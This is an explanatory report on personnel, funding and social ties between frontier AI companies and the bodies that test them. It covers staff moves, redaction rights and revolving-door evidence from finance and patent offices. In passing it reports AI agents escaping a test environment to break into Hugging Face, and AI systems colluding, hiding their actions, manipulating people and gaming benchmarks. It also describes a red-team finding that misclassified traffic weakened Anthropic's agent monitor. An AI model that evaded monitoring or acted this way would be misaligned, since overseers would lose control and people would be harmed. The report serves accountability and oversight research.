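# Personnel ties and shared community between AI developers and their testers

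## Who tests frontier AI models and what independence means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A much smaller group of outside organizations, usually called evaluators, tests the models for dangerous abilities and behavior, or reviews the companies' claims about the models' safety.

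Some people who test frontier AI models used to work for the companies that develop them, and some may work for them again. Testers can own shares in a company they assess, share an office or a house with its staff, or draw a salary from donors who have invested in it. Such ties do not prove that any test result was wrong, but they matter more than they did a few years ago because in 2026 companies started letting testers into their offices to examine material that the public will never see.

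### What a test consists of

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described its main testing methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post it published before changing its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. Automated question sets check whether a model can give instructions or solve problems in a dangerous field. Agent tests give the model software tools and a long task, often finding a string of text hidden on a target computer. In red teaming, specialists spend hours trying to get harmful help from the model. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools, such as internet search.

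All of this depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Testers rewrite the prompts, train the model further on similar tasks, get round its safeguards and build helper software around it. AISI admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to reach the ceiling that a motivated attacker might reach. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers stopped too soon. A tester who would rather find nothing can easily do less elicitation, without falsifying anything. AISI also runs quick automated tests first and moves to slower work with experts only if the results are concerning or surprising, so someone has to judge what counts as surprising.

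Tests of behavior, such as whether a model would deceive its operators or resist control, have an even weaker basis. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR staff member Cotra (2026) argued that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. If Cotra is right, these assessments depend largely on the assessors' judgment, so it is reasonable to ask who the assessors are.

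### The evaluators

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It began as part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and announced in December 2023 that it had a new name and had become a separate organization. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Donations pay for most of its work. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier companies, but it uses a large amount of free model access from the companies.

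Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models scheme, meaning covertly pursue aims that their developers did not intend. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster, sometimes using versions with the safeguards removed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, builds tools for inspecting how AI systems behave and has published proposals on how inside access should work. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, has lent staff to METR's investigations. Accenture, a very large commercial consulting firm, is a recent arrival with no roots in the AI safety community.

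Governments also test frontier models, through bodies such as the UK institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI points out that a state body can use national security information in its tests, which a nonprofit usually cannot.

### Why companies open the door

Until recently, companies usually gave evaluators remote access to a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists limitations of this arrangement. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before its public release. Others depend on the monitoring and procedures around the model as much as on the model itself. Models can also increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use.

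An embedded assessment is meant to fix this by giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's to a company's systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares these evaluators with the inspectors who work on site at banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses.

AI companies have their own reasons to agree to outside testing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it wants to show the material to outsiders and have them report reasoned conclusions. Testing also serves the companies' own interests, because an evaluator may find a weakness before it causes an incident. Charnock and colleagues quote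 OpenAI's admission that one such incident brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Companies also face outside pressure. Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, and some laws now require outside audits.

The companies can still withdraw the access they have granted. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers its title's question with a flat no, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Unlike bank examiners, who have statutory authority, evaluators at AI companies mostly work by invitation, so they have an interest in being invited back.

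### Three embedded assessments

The first embedded assessment took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. One flaw caused the system to misclassify some of the agents' traffic, which made it much less likely that anyone would check that traffic. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is a strong argument for inside access. However, because only one person did the assessment, any personal bias would have affected all of it.

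The second followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in all, although the plan had been a single two-day visit at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first to clear up questions about how it had assembled the data and then to supply a fuller set of transcripts after they had complained of gaps.

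OpenAI set the scope, which covered June 26 to July 13 and excluded both the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's handling of the affair. Nearly all the transcripts the team read dated from July 7 or later, and Fortune (2026) gave the window as July 7 to 13. The team took no fee but used roughly $400,000 worth of free model access. It could not query the model involved, and it had so much material that it left much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

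Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in September 2026 to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, and Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, made a similar commitment soon after. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Their access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. METR's *Updates* for October 22 reports that a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system.

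### Who controls the text

The public sees an evaluator's findings only after the company has read them, and the terms of this review vary considerably between assessments.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies. METR offered participants a "silent exit", which let a company drop out without public notice. Readers of such a report cannot know whether it includes every company that took part. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed the investigators thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company had contained more than a hundred.

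Anthropic's terms for reviewers changed within weeks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let the company veto publication or strike any passage. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analyses under the October arrangement. It can still require redactions.

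Anthropic used that right heavily in the first weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors move faster. METR was still free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to say whether they rested on redacted material, which they did.

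The agreement with a veto led to no cuts, while the terms that followed led to deep ones. This makes sense because the earlier reviewers had seen only a single internal document, and the later ones had seen material that Anthropic badly wanted to keep confidential. Better access makes an assessment more informative, but it also leaves the reader with more to take on trust. METR (2026) explained in a post on confidentiality that it restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, so even their colleagues may be unable to check the evidence. When few people can check it, the reader has to rely on the judgment of those who saw it, and it is fair to ask about their shareholdings, housemates and job prospects.

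To reduce the problem, Charnock and colleagues recommend contracts that require detailed public reports at least every quarter and tightly define the right to redact. Evaluators would keep editorial control and have to state whether any redaction affects their conclusions, and METR already has something like this last arrangement. Readers would still be unable to see the redacted evidence.

### Conflict of interest, bias, capture and independence

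A conflict of interest is a personal or organizational interest that could bias a tester's judgment, whether or not it does. Bias is an actual distortion of that judgment. Suppose a tester owns shares in a company, runs a set of tasks that a colleague chose in advance, and reports that the company's model can do something dangerous. The shares fall and the tester loses money. This tester had a conflict of interest but was not biased. A tester with no shares, no friends at the company and no wish to work there can still be biased. Someone who has argued for ten years that language models cannot plan might underestimate the model by giving up on a planning task after two prompts. Someone who has called the company reckless could just as easily overstate the danger by reading sabotage into an ambiguous transcript.

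Wijk and colleagues disclosed that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in. They wrote that these concerns affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. This is an organizational conflict of interest, but readers could judge whether it produced any bias only by comparing the drafts.

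Capture is the steady bending of an institution's oversight, over years, toward the interests of those it oversees, through their influence. A public institute could have secure funding, a legal right of access and staff who own no shares, and still be captured. Its testers might learn which threats are realistic from the company's engineers, because nobody else knows the systems so well, and drop a few tests each year that the engineers find silly. Even if every published result were accurate and nobody profited, after five years the institute might test only what the company is happy to see it test. Capture through shared identity, status, friendship and belief is called cultural capture. A tester who slants one report to protect a shareholding is biased, but the institute has not been captured if it catches the error and tightens its checks.

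Financial auditors have long distinguished between independence in fact and independence in appearance. Independence in fact is actual freedom from influence, while independence in appearance depends on whether a reasonable, informed outsider would believe the tester is free from influence. A tester who lives with a company's employee, never talks about work at home and grades transcripts without knowing whose model produced them may be entirely independent in fact, but few outsiders would believe it. A tester who discloses no conflicts but secretly plans to apply for a job at the company next spring would appear independent but might not be independent in fact.

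The appearance of independence matters because outsiders have little else to go on. AISI lists the removal of "real or perceived" conflicts as one of the benefits of third-party testing. Gyges's criticism is largely about appearance. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered conflicted. This is a serious concern, but it does not show that METR got anything wrong.

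### Five kinds of tie, and the case of researcher R

The ties between testers and companies fall into five kinds. *Past employment* gives a tester knowledge of a company's systems, along with loyalties or grudges. *Current or prospective employment* means a job the tester has, wants or might get at the company, which can discourage a harsh report. *Personal finances* include shares, options and other holdings whose value depends on how the company does. *Shared funders* are donors or investors who support an evaluator and also have a stake in a company it assesses. *Social life and belief* includes friends, partners, housemates and shared offices, as well as a common outlook on what AI will do and who can be trusted with it.

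In a hypothetical case, one researcher has several of these ties at once. Researcher R left company A nine months ago and now works for an evaluator. R still holds $5 million in company A stock and shares a house with one of its employees. Company A has also approached R about a job. The evaluator now asks R to assess company A's newest model.

R has four of the five ties. The fifth, a shared funder, would be a tie of R's employer, and R might not know about it. The financial tie is the easiest to quantify. If a bad finding delayed the release and cut A's value by 2%, R would lose $100,000 on paper. The effects of the other ties can't be calculated this way, and they could bias R for or against A. R may have left A in anger, or may be so anxious to look impartial that the report comes out too harsh. R may also be the best person for the job, since someone who worked on A's systems nine months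 ago could spot the kind of flaw that METR found at Anthropic, which an ordinary outsider would probably have missed.

Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. If that applies to individual staff as well as to organizations, R does not qualify. Even if R sold the shares, R would still live with someone who works at A and have an unanswered job approach from A.

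## Who has moved between AI companies, evaluators and government institutes

### From companies to evaluators

Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. She later built ARC Evals, the team at the Alignment Research Center that became METR. Paul Christiano, who founded the center, also came from OpenAI, where he led research on aligning language models.

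Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI for METR in 2025. METR credits him under "Evaluations and infrastructure" in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which assessed OpenAI and three other companies. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who published two long critiques of the evaluators in late 2026, thinks readers should have been warned. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the report's conflict-of-interest checklist does not mention Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI. The checklist comes from AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on independence, access and transparency for outside evaluations. The forum is a group of twelve research organizations.

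AEF-1 covers only whether anyone on the evaluation staff works for the company or a direct competitor at the same time, so METR could fill in the checklist correctly and still leave out Cunningham's past employment. Readers also can't tell from the credit whether he judged anything about OpenAI. A former employee who set up the servers is in a very different position from one who decided how worrying a transcript was.

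Joe Benton of Anthropic's safety team and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind's artificial general intelligence safety team also left for METR in late August 2026. Engels wrote on X that he had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*谷歌研究员离职警告*, 2026). At METR he planned to study what causes misalignment, whether existing safeguards are good enough, and whether the industry can solve the problem at all.

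Both men explained themselves in public. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) reported that Engels thinks the chance of AI causing "immense harm" within five years is frighteningly high. He pointed to recent incidents in which AI systems had colluded with each other, broken into companies, hidden what they were doing and manipulated people. He was bothered less by the severity of any single incident than by what the incidents implied about the reliability of increasingly autonomous systems.

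In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He also thought that a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out, and that politicians would not act while outsiders could see so little. He wanted to change the companies' incentives by showing that independent checks are possible.

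Other former company staff run or advise organizations in or close to the field of AI evaluation. Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, is chief executive and co-founder of Guidelight, which belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum. He has also worked at a Georgetown University research center and at a grantmaker, and did not move directly from OpenAI to Guidelight. Devin Kim, a former leader at the AI company xAI, became president of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Kim is a borderline case because the center does research and advocacy, and testing companies' models is not its main work.

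### From companies to government

The UK institute filled two of its top technical jobs with people from the companies. Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and then at Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, had worked on governance at OpenAI. In April 2024 the US government announced that Christiano would be head of AI safety at its new institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute.

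Barnes, Christiano, Irving and Leung had therefore all worked at OpenAI at some point. This would be alarming if the company had placed them in the bodies that check it, but the small pool of experienced people could also explain it. In the late 2010s, OpenAI was one of very few employers anywhere that paid people to work on the safety of advanced AI, so anyone hiring experienced people in 2023 would have met a lot of OpenAI alumni. This explanation doesn't remove the tie, but it means the tie would probably exist even if nobody had wanted it.

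The Trump administration has since reorganized the American institute into CAISI, and in April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run it. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His LinkedIn profile listed him on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. He would have moved almost directly from Anthropic, which CAISI tests, to leading CAISI.

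Burns soon lost the job, and there are two accounts of why. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that Burns had been director and that officials asked him to resign once the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked someone else, and that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve.

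If the Post is right, this is the clearest known case of a government turning someone away from a testing body because of past work at an AI company. It is much less clear that officials were concerned about a conflict of interest. They may have feared that Burns would favor Anthropic, or they may not have wanted anyone from Anthropic, whatever he would have done in the job. Only the first motive would have been about protecting the tests. A conflict-of-interest rule would also normally have allowed a milder step, such as keeping Burns out of assessments of Anthropic's models while he ran everything else.

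None of the jobs that MeriTalk listed for the department's replacement, Chris Fall, was at a frontier AI company. He had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, and had earlier run the Department of Energy's Office of Science. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he resigned in July, three months after his appointment. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University who directs the agency that houses CAISI, took over as acting director.

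By November CAISI still had no permanent leader. It had stopped publishing its research and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI ended the year with a head from outside the industry, but it faced new doubts about whether it was independent of the government. It had also lost a director with recent experience at two of the companies it tests.

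### From evaluators and institutes to companies

People also move from government institutes to AI companies, usually with less publicity. The best-known example is Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, who left in February 2025 and then joined Anthropic to lead its work on using AI for the public good, which it calls beneficial deployments. Kelly had come to the institute from the White House rather than an AI company, so a check of the staff's previous employers would have found no tie between her and the industry.

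Moves from testers to AI companies probably attract less attention partly because nobody has much reason to publicize them. A researcher who leaves a company because he fears for humanity writes a post that newspapers cover, while a tester who joins a company updates a profile page. A public record built from news stories will therefore heavily overrepresent people leaving companies, and it is not good evidence that more people move in that direction.

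A tester who joins a company raises different problems from a former employee who becomes a tester. The move can cast doubt on the tester's past work, because readers may wonder when the tester started wanting the job. One METR assessor, for example, was in talks with Anthropic about a job during an assessment of the company. The tester also knows how the evaluator works, including which tasks it holds back, how long its staff keep trying before they give up, and what kind of evidence alarms them. The company could use that knowledge to build better safeguards, or to train a model that does better on the tests but not elsewhere. The tester's former colleagues also now have a friend at a company they may have to assess.

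None of this makes the move improper, since AI companies need people who know how to test for danger, and a good tester may well improve a company's internal safety work. But a company benefits from hiring an evaluator's staff even if every report they wrote was honest, and a rule that covers only testers' past jobs will not address that benefit.

Former officials can also join nonprofits instead of AI companies. Jeremy Pelter briefly led the US Department of Commerce, which contains CAISI, as acting secretary. He later became chief operating officer of the Frontier Security Institute, which the Center for AI Safety set up in 2026.

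### Crossing without changing jobs

A person can work for both an AI developer and an evaluator without leaving one for the other. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI systems could be used to persuade people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card, the document in which the company describes the model and the safety tests it ran. He later coauthored a Transluce report that evaluated how GPT-4o and other AI models behave in conversations about mental health.

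Bak-Coleman presents this as a gap in AEF-1, since a consulting job that has ended is not simultaneous employment. He is right about the wording. Hewitt's case seems milder than Cunningham's because consultants usually spend less time at a company than employees do and have less of their career tied up in it. But it also seems more awkward, because Hewitt contributed to OpenAI's safety work on a particular model and then helped to evaluate the same model from outside. Accountants call this a self-review threat, because people tend to be poor judges of work they contributed to. The threat would be serious if the Transluce report had re-examined persuasion, but the report looked at mental health, which only partly overlaps with persuasion, so Hewitt was mostly not evaluating his own work. A one-line disclosure would have let readers decide this for themselves.

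Board members and advisers are harder to classify. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives this as an example of names that recur across supposedly separate organizations. Dattani's roles don't link either evaluator to an AI company, but they matter if someone cites Transluce's agreement with METR as a second opinion, because his ties to both make the two evaluators less separate. How much less depends on what he did as an adviser. Board members rarely see transcripts, but they can influence who gets hired and which companies the organization works with.

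Organizations can also be tied to each other through partnerships, funding and contracts. METR lists the UK institute as both a partner and a funder, and it has a paid contract to give the European AI Office technical help in assessing loss-of-control risks. METR's findings and the UK institute's are therefore not entirely independent of each other, even if no individual has worked for both.

### How many people have moved

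Named cases can't show how common these moves are. Bak-Coleman's first critique includes an interactive map of the connections between AI companies, evaluators and charities linked to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has funded much of AI safety. He concludes that staff "move freely" among the three groups, and says many of the Forum's member organizations are full of people who used to work for AI companies or for charities in this network.

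The map is useful for tracing a particular connection back to its source, but it is not a count. Bak-Coleman says that it is far from exhaustive and that he relied heavily on AI to put it together, and he invites corrections. Even with better data, the map couldn't show what share of testers have ties to AI companies, because testers without such ties add no lines to it. It would likely look dense whether 80% of testers came from companies or only 15% did, as long as there were enough of them to draw.

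In late November 2026, METR's staff page named 25 technical staff, including Engels and Cunningham. Those two make up 8% of the list, but the share who have worked at AI companies is quite possibly well above that, because the page gives only names and job titles and some of the other 23 may have worked at one too. The 25 also exclude Barnes, because METR lists its leadership separately. Counting her would add only one person, but a founder has far more influence over an organization than one staff member does.

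A proper count would start with everyone who worked at an evaluator or institute on a given date, including people with no company ties, and trace their earlier and later jobs. It would distinguish a summer internship from five years on a safety team, and people who judge results from people who maintain the computers. Without a count like this, "many" is about as precise as an honest estimate can be.

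### What a former employee brings

Past employment can affect a tester in several, sometimes opposing, ways, though people treat it as one kind of tie.

Critics usually worry about loyalty and gratitude. A former employee may owe their career to the company, and may still like and respect the people there. As a mild example, Benton writes warmly in his post about Evan Hubinger, his old manager at Anthropic, and vouches for Hubinger's sincerity about the danger of AI. He also writes that many people he knows in company safety teams want to do what is right for the world. He may be right about both, but a tester who already believes that a company's staff are sincere will probably read an ambiguous explanation from them more kindly than a stranger would. Even a small effect can matter, because so much of the work is judging ambiguous material.

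Habits of thought are harder to notice because they feel like common sense to the person who has them. Someone who spent three years at a company learned there what a normal safety process looks like, which risks to take seriously and which to dismiss as science fiction. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) admits that for years he played down colleagues' warnings and believed "what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. He was a university researcher for most of that time, so people can reason this way without working for a company. Those who do work for one don't automatically stop reasoning this way when they leave.

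A grievance can bias a tester in the opposite direction. People sometimes leave jobs because a manager passed them over or because they lost an argument about something they cared about. A tester with that history may look for proof that they were right.

Former employees also bring inside knowledge, which is not a bias and is the main reason to hire them. Benton presumably knows things about how Anthropic's safety team works that an outsider would need weeks to learn. This knowledge goes out of date quickly because the field changes so fast, and confidentiality agreements may limit how a former employee can use it. Like loyalty to a company, it grows with time spent there and fades afterward, so an evaluator that insists on people whose ties have weakened will tend to get people whose knowledge is out of date.

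Nobody knows how long these ties take to fade, but scientific journals have had to pick a period. *PNAS*, for example, asks authors to declare competing interests from the 48 months before submission. By that standard, Cunningham's time at OpenAI still counted when METR published the *Frontier Risk Report*, while Barnes's no longer did. Any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but a fixed period at least gets ties disclosed without asking testers to judge how loyal they still feel, which they are badly placed to do.

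A past job at one company can also affect how an evaluator judges its competitors. If Benton assessed an OpenAI model, he would be a recent employee of its main rival. He might be harsher on OpenAI than on Anthropic without meaning to be, because Anthropic's way of doing things is the one he knows. In his post, he notes that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, and attributes this partly to luck. That is fairly even-handed for someone who had left Anthropic two weeks earlier, but it doesn't establish how he would grade a transcript.

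### Departures in protest

Many of the best-known departures have been protests, and people who quit in protest might seem the safest testers. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had grasped it and were racing anyway. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity vested and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic (*Scoop*, 2026).

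Coxon's exit was the most public of several. In one week in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher left, partly to write poetry, and an OpenAI researcher left over ethical concerns, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after failing to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. His *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes his campaign against the deal, which included a lunch with Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists.

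Whether a protester is biased against a particular company depends on what the protest was about. Engels wrote that all AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, and Benton wrote that the problem is not about one particular company. Neither was mainly complaining about his own employer. Their strong opinions about the whole industry would push their assessments of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in roughly the same direction. Turner's complaint is against Google specifically. If an evaluator asked him to assess a Google model, a sensible reader would want to know about the complaint, although the Pentagon deal has no bearing on whether the model can help someone build a weapon. His departure would matter much less if he were assessing another company's model.

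Reputation can also create a conflict of interest, even when no money is involved. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views within days. Someone who has told that many people that a company is gambling with their lives has a lot to lose if its next model turns out to be well controlled. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of Engels, who has said publicly that the risk is frighteningly high and whose job now includes finding out whether the safeguards are good enough. It would be equally true of a tester who had built a career on calling such fears absurd. If strong public opinions disqualified people, evaluators could hire only those who had never thought about the subject or had kept quiet about it.

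Bias against a company is easier to catch than bias in its favor. A company has every reason to object when a former employee with a grudge exaggerates a danger, and it has the data to show where the tester went wrong. If a loyal former employee overlooks a danger, the company has no reason to complain and the public has no way to know. An evaluator that can't find perfectly neutral people might therefore prefer someone who left in protest, provided that the company gets to respond and somebody else also reads the transcripts. False alarms can still delay a useful model, though, and after two or three of them people may stop listening to the evaluator.

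On October 8, 2026, Bengio addressed an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, telling those who truly put safety first that it was time to quit the frontier companies. He argued that safety work inside the companies was not doing enough to slow a dangerous race. He said he was not judging those who stay, and granted that they have far more information and resources than anyone outside. He could also use people who leave at LawZero, the nonprofit he runs, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that it lacked time and people. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

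If company staff took his advice in large numbers, the evaluators would have many more experienced people to choose from. But the people who left would be those who found an appeal like Bengio's convincing, so the evaluators would draw even more of their staff from people who already believe that the companies are dangerous. The companies would keep the people the appeal had failed to convince. That could make an embedded assessment harder, because the outsiders depend on employees who are willing to point out where the problems are. Benton says that many of his former colleagues at Anthropic are terrified of what they are building, and those are probably the people an evaluator would most want to find still working there.

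## How the prospect of a job can affect a tester's judgment

The job a tester hopes to get next may matter more than their past jobs, because a report written today can still affect who gets hired. Unlike past jobs, that hoped-for job usually isn't on record. Economists and lawyers have argued for decades about this kind of influence in finance and government. They call it the revolving door, meaning the movement of staff in both directions between an industry and the bodies that check it. The debate has produced two accounts with nearly opposite predictions.

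### Going easy or showing off

On the pessimistic account, testers try to win favor with companies that might hire them. A tester knows that a few companies could pay far more than an evaluator does, and expects managers there to remember who made trouble. So the tester picks the milder reading of an ambiguous transcript, and might also stop eliciting a little early or skip an awkward question in an interview. The resulting report is gentler on the company and improves the tester's chance of a job. This can happen without anyone proposing a deal, and the tester may not even notice that their judgment has shifted.

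Bak-Coleman tells a cruder version in which the evaluator is a rag doll. Halfway through an evaluation, the company offers the doll a job at four times its salary plus equity, and the doll writes a favorable report and accepts. Real cases are probably subtler, since a tester who knowingly traded a favorable report for a job would be risking their career.

In the optimistic account, the same ambition to be hired makes a tester more thorough. A company wants to hire someone who can find problems its own staff missed, and a tester can prove this ability convincingly only by finding such problems. An ambitious tester therefore tries more attacks, reads more transcripts and writes a report that other experts will admire. The report briefly embarrasses the company, which then contacts the tester about a job. Academics call this skill-signaling account the "human capital" hypothesis and the favor-seeking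 account "rent seeking".

If favor-seeking dominates, testers are likely to be lenient toward the company that later hires them, and perhaps toward others that might. They are likely to be more lenient when those companies are recruiting, and their findings are likely to prove unreliable. If skill-signaling dominates, testers who later leave for industry are likely to be stricter than colleagues who stay, whichever company they assess, and at least as accurate.

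The effect of a possible job on a tester's judgment is hard to study because the tester's opinion of a developer can influence both the marks and the choice of employer. A tester who honestly believes that company A is the most careful developer will tend to give it good marks and will also want to work there. The good marks and the later job would then occur together even if the prospect of the job had no influence on the marks.

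### A worked example

A simpler version of the hypothetical case leaves out researcher R's shares and housemate. R has one week left in an assessment of company A and can either write up the existing findings or spend the week investigating something that looks wrong. A job at A, or at a similar company, would be worth $1 million more to R than staying in the current job.

Suppose a job offer from A is worth $1 million to R, and going easy on A raises R's chance of getting one by 10 percentage points through goodwill. Going easy is then worth $100,000 to R. Being thorough raises R's chance of an equally good offer from some employer by 20 points, but only if employers can tell that the work was good. If there is a 90% chance that they can, being thorough is worth 0.9 × 0.2 × $1 million, or $180,000.

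| Situation | Chance that employers can judge the work | Value of going easy | Value of being thorough |
|---|---|---|---|
| R may find a flaw that A's engineers can reproduce | 90% | $100,000 | $180,000 |
| R has to interpret ambiguous, confidential transcripts | 20% | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| R may find a reproducible flaw, but A is already discussing a job with R, so goodwill adds 30 points | 90% | $300,000 | $180,000 |

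The numbers are invented, but they show what the answer depends on. If goodwill is worth 10 points and skill 20, R does better by being thorough whenever employers are more likely than not to judge the work. Once R has a particular job in prospect and goodwill is worth 30 points, R does better by being gentle, even if everyone can see how good the work is. That last result assumes that the people hiring at A prefer a gentle report. If they want the toughest tester they can find, thoroughness earns goodwill too, and R has no reason to hold back.

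The pay gap multiplies both incentives equally, so its size doesn't change which one is stronger. But a larger gap widens the difference between them, and that difference can outweigh R's reasons to be honest that have nothing to do with salary, such as pride in the work and fear of exposure. Suppose these reasons are worth $150,000 to R. With the ambiguous transcripts, going easy is ahead by only $60,000, so R stays honest. If the job were worth $5 million, going easy would be ahead by $300,000, and R might go easy.

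### Credit analysts and patent examiners

Credit rating agencies grade companies on how likely they are to repay their debts, and the agencies' analysts sometimes leave to work for a company they have been grading. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied these moves. Because several agencies usually rate the same company, the study could compare the rating from the departing analyst's agency with the other agencies' ratings and track how the gap changed before the analyst left. A real improvement in the company's finances should raise all the ratings, so it can't explain a gap that opens between them.

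Credit rating analysts gave their future employers inflated ratings before they switched jobs, but showed no sign of inflating their ratings of other companies. The average inflation was well under one notch (the step from A to A-minus, for example). That is small, but it could matter a lot to a company just below the rating that many investors treat as the minimum. Market measures of credit quality also suggested that the inflated ratings had become less informative.

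*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) covers more than a million decisions at the US patent office. Examiners there decide whether an application deserves a patent, and many later join the firms that file applications on behalf of inventors. Examiners granted between 10% and 20% more patents to the firms that later hired them.

Much of this leniency extended to firms that an examiner might have wanted to join but never did. Tabakovic and Wollmann identified such firms partly by geography, assuming that people like to work near where they studied. The leniency was strongest in years when firms were hiring, and the resulting patents drew fewer citations, a rough sign of lower quality. The timing is hard to explain by honest admiration, since examiners have no obvious reason to think better of a firm when it is hiring.

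### Securities lawyers and banking regulators

Evidence from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) mostly contradicts the idea that the prospect of a job makes officials more lenient. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured how aggressive enforcement was by the money the SEC collected relative to the harm, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC pursued the chief executive. On average, enforcement was tougher when the lawyer later joined a private law firm. The study found some signs of favor-seeking, but only in a subset of the lawyers.

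Tougher enforcement isn't necessarily better. A lawyer who wants to impress future employers might push for a large penalty in a case that deserved a small one, and that would count as a success by these measures.

*The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used tens of thousands of career histories from public CVs to compare the movement of staff into and out of American banking agencies with the number of enforcement actions in each state. More people moved in both directions when enforcement was intense, although departures rose less than arrivals. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, one would expect them to leave for banks when enforcement was slack. Because the study measured staff movements, it has no effect size for leniency to compare with the patent result.

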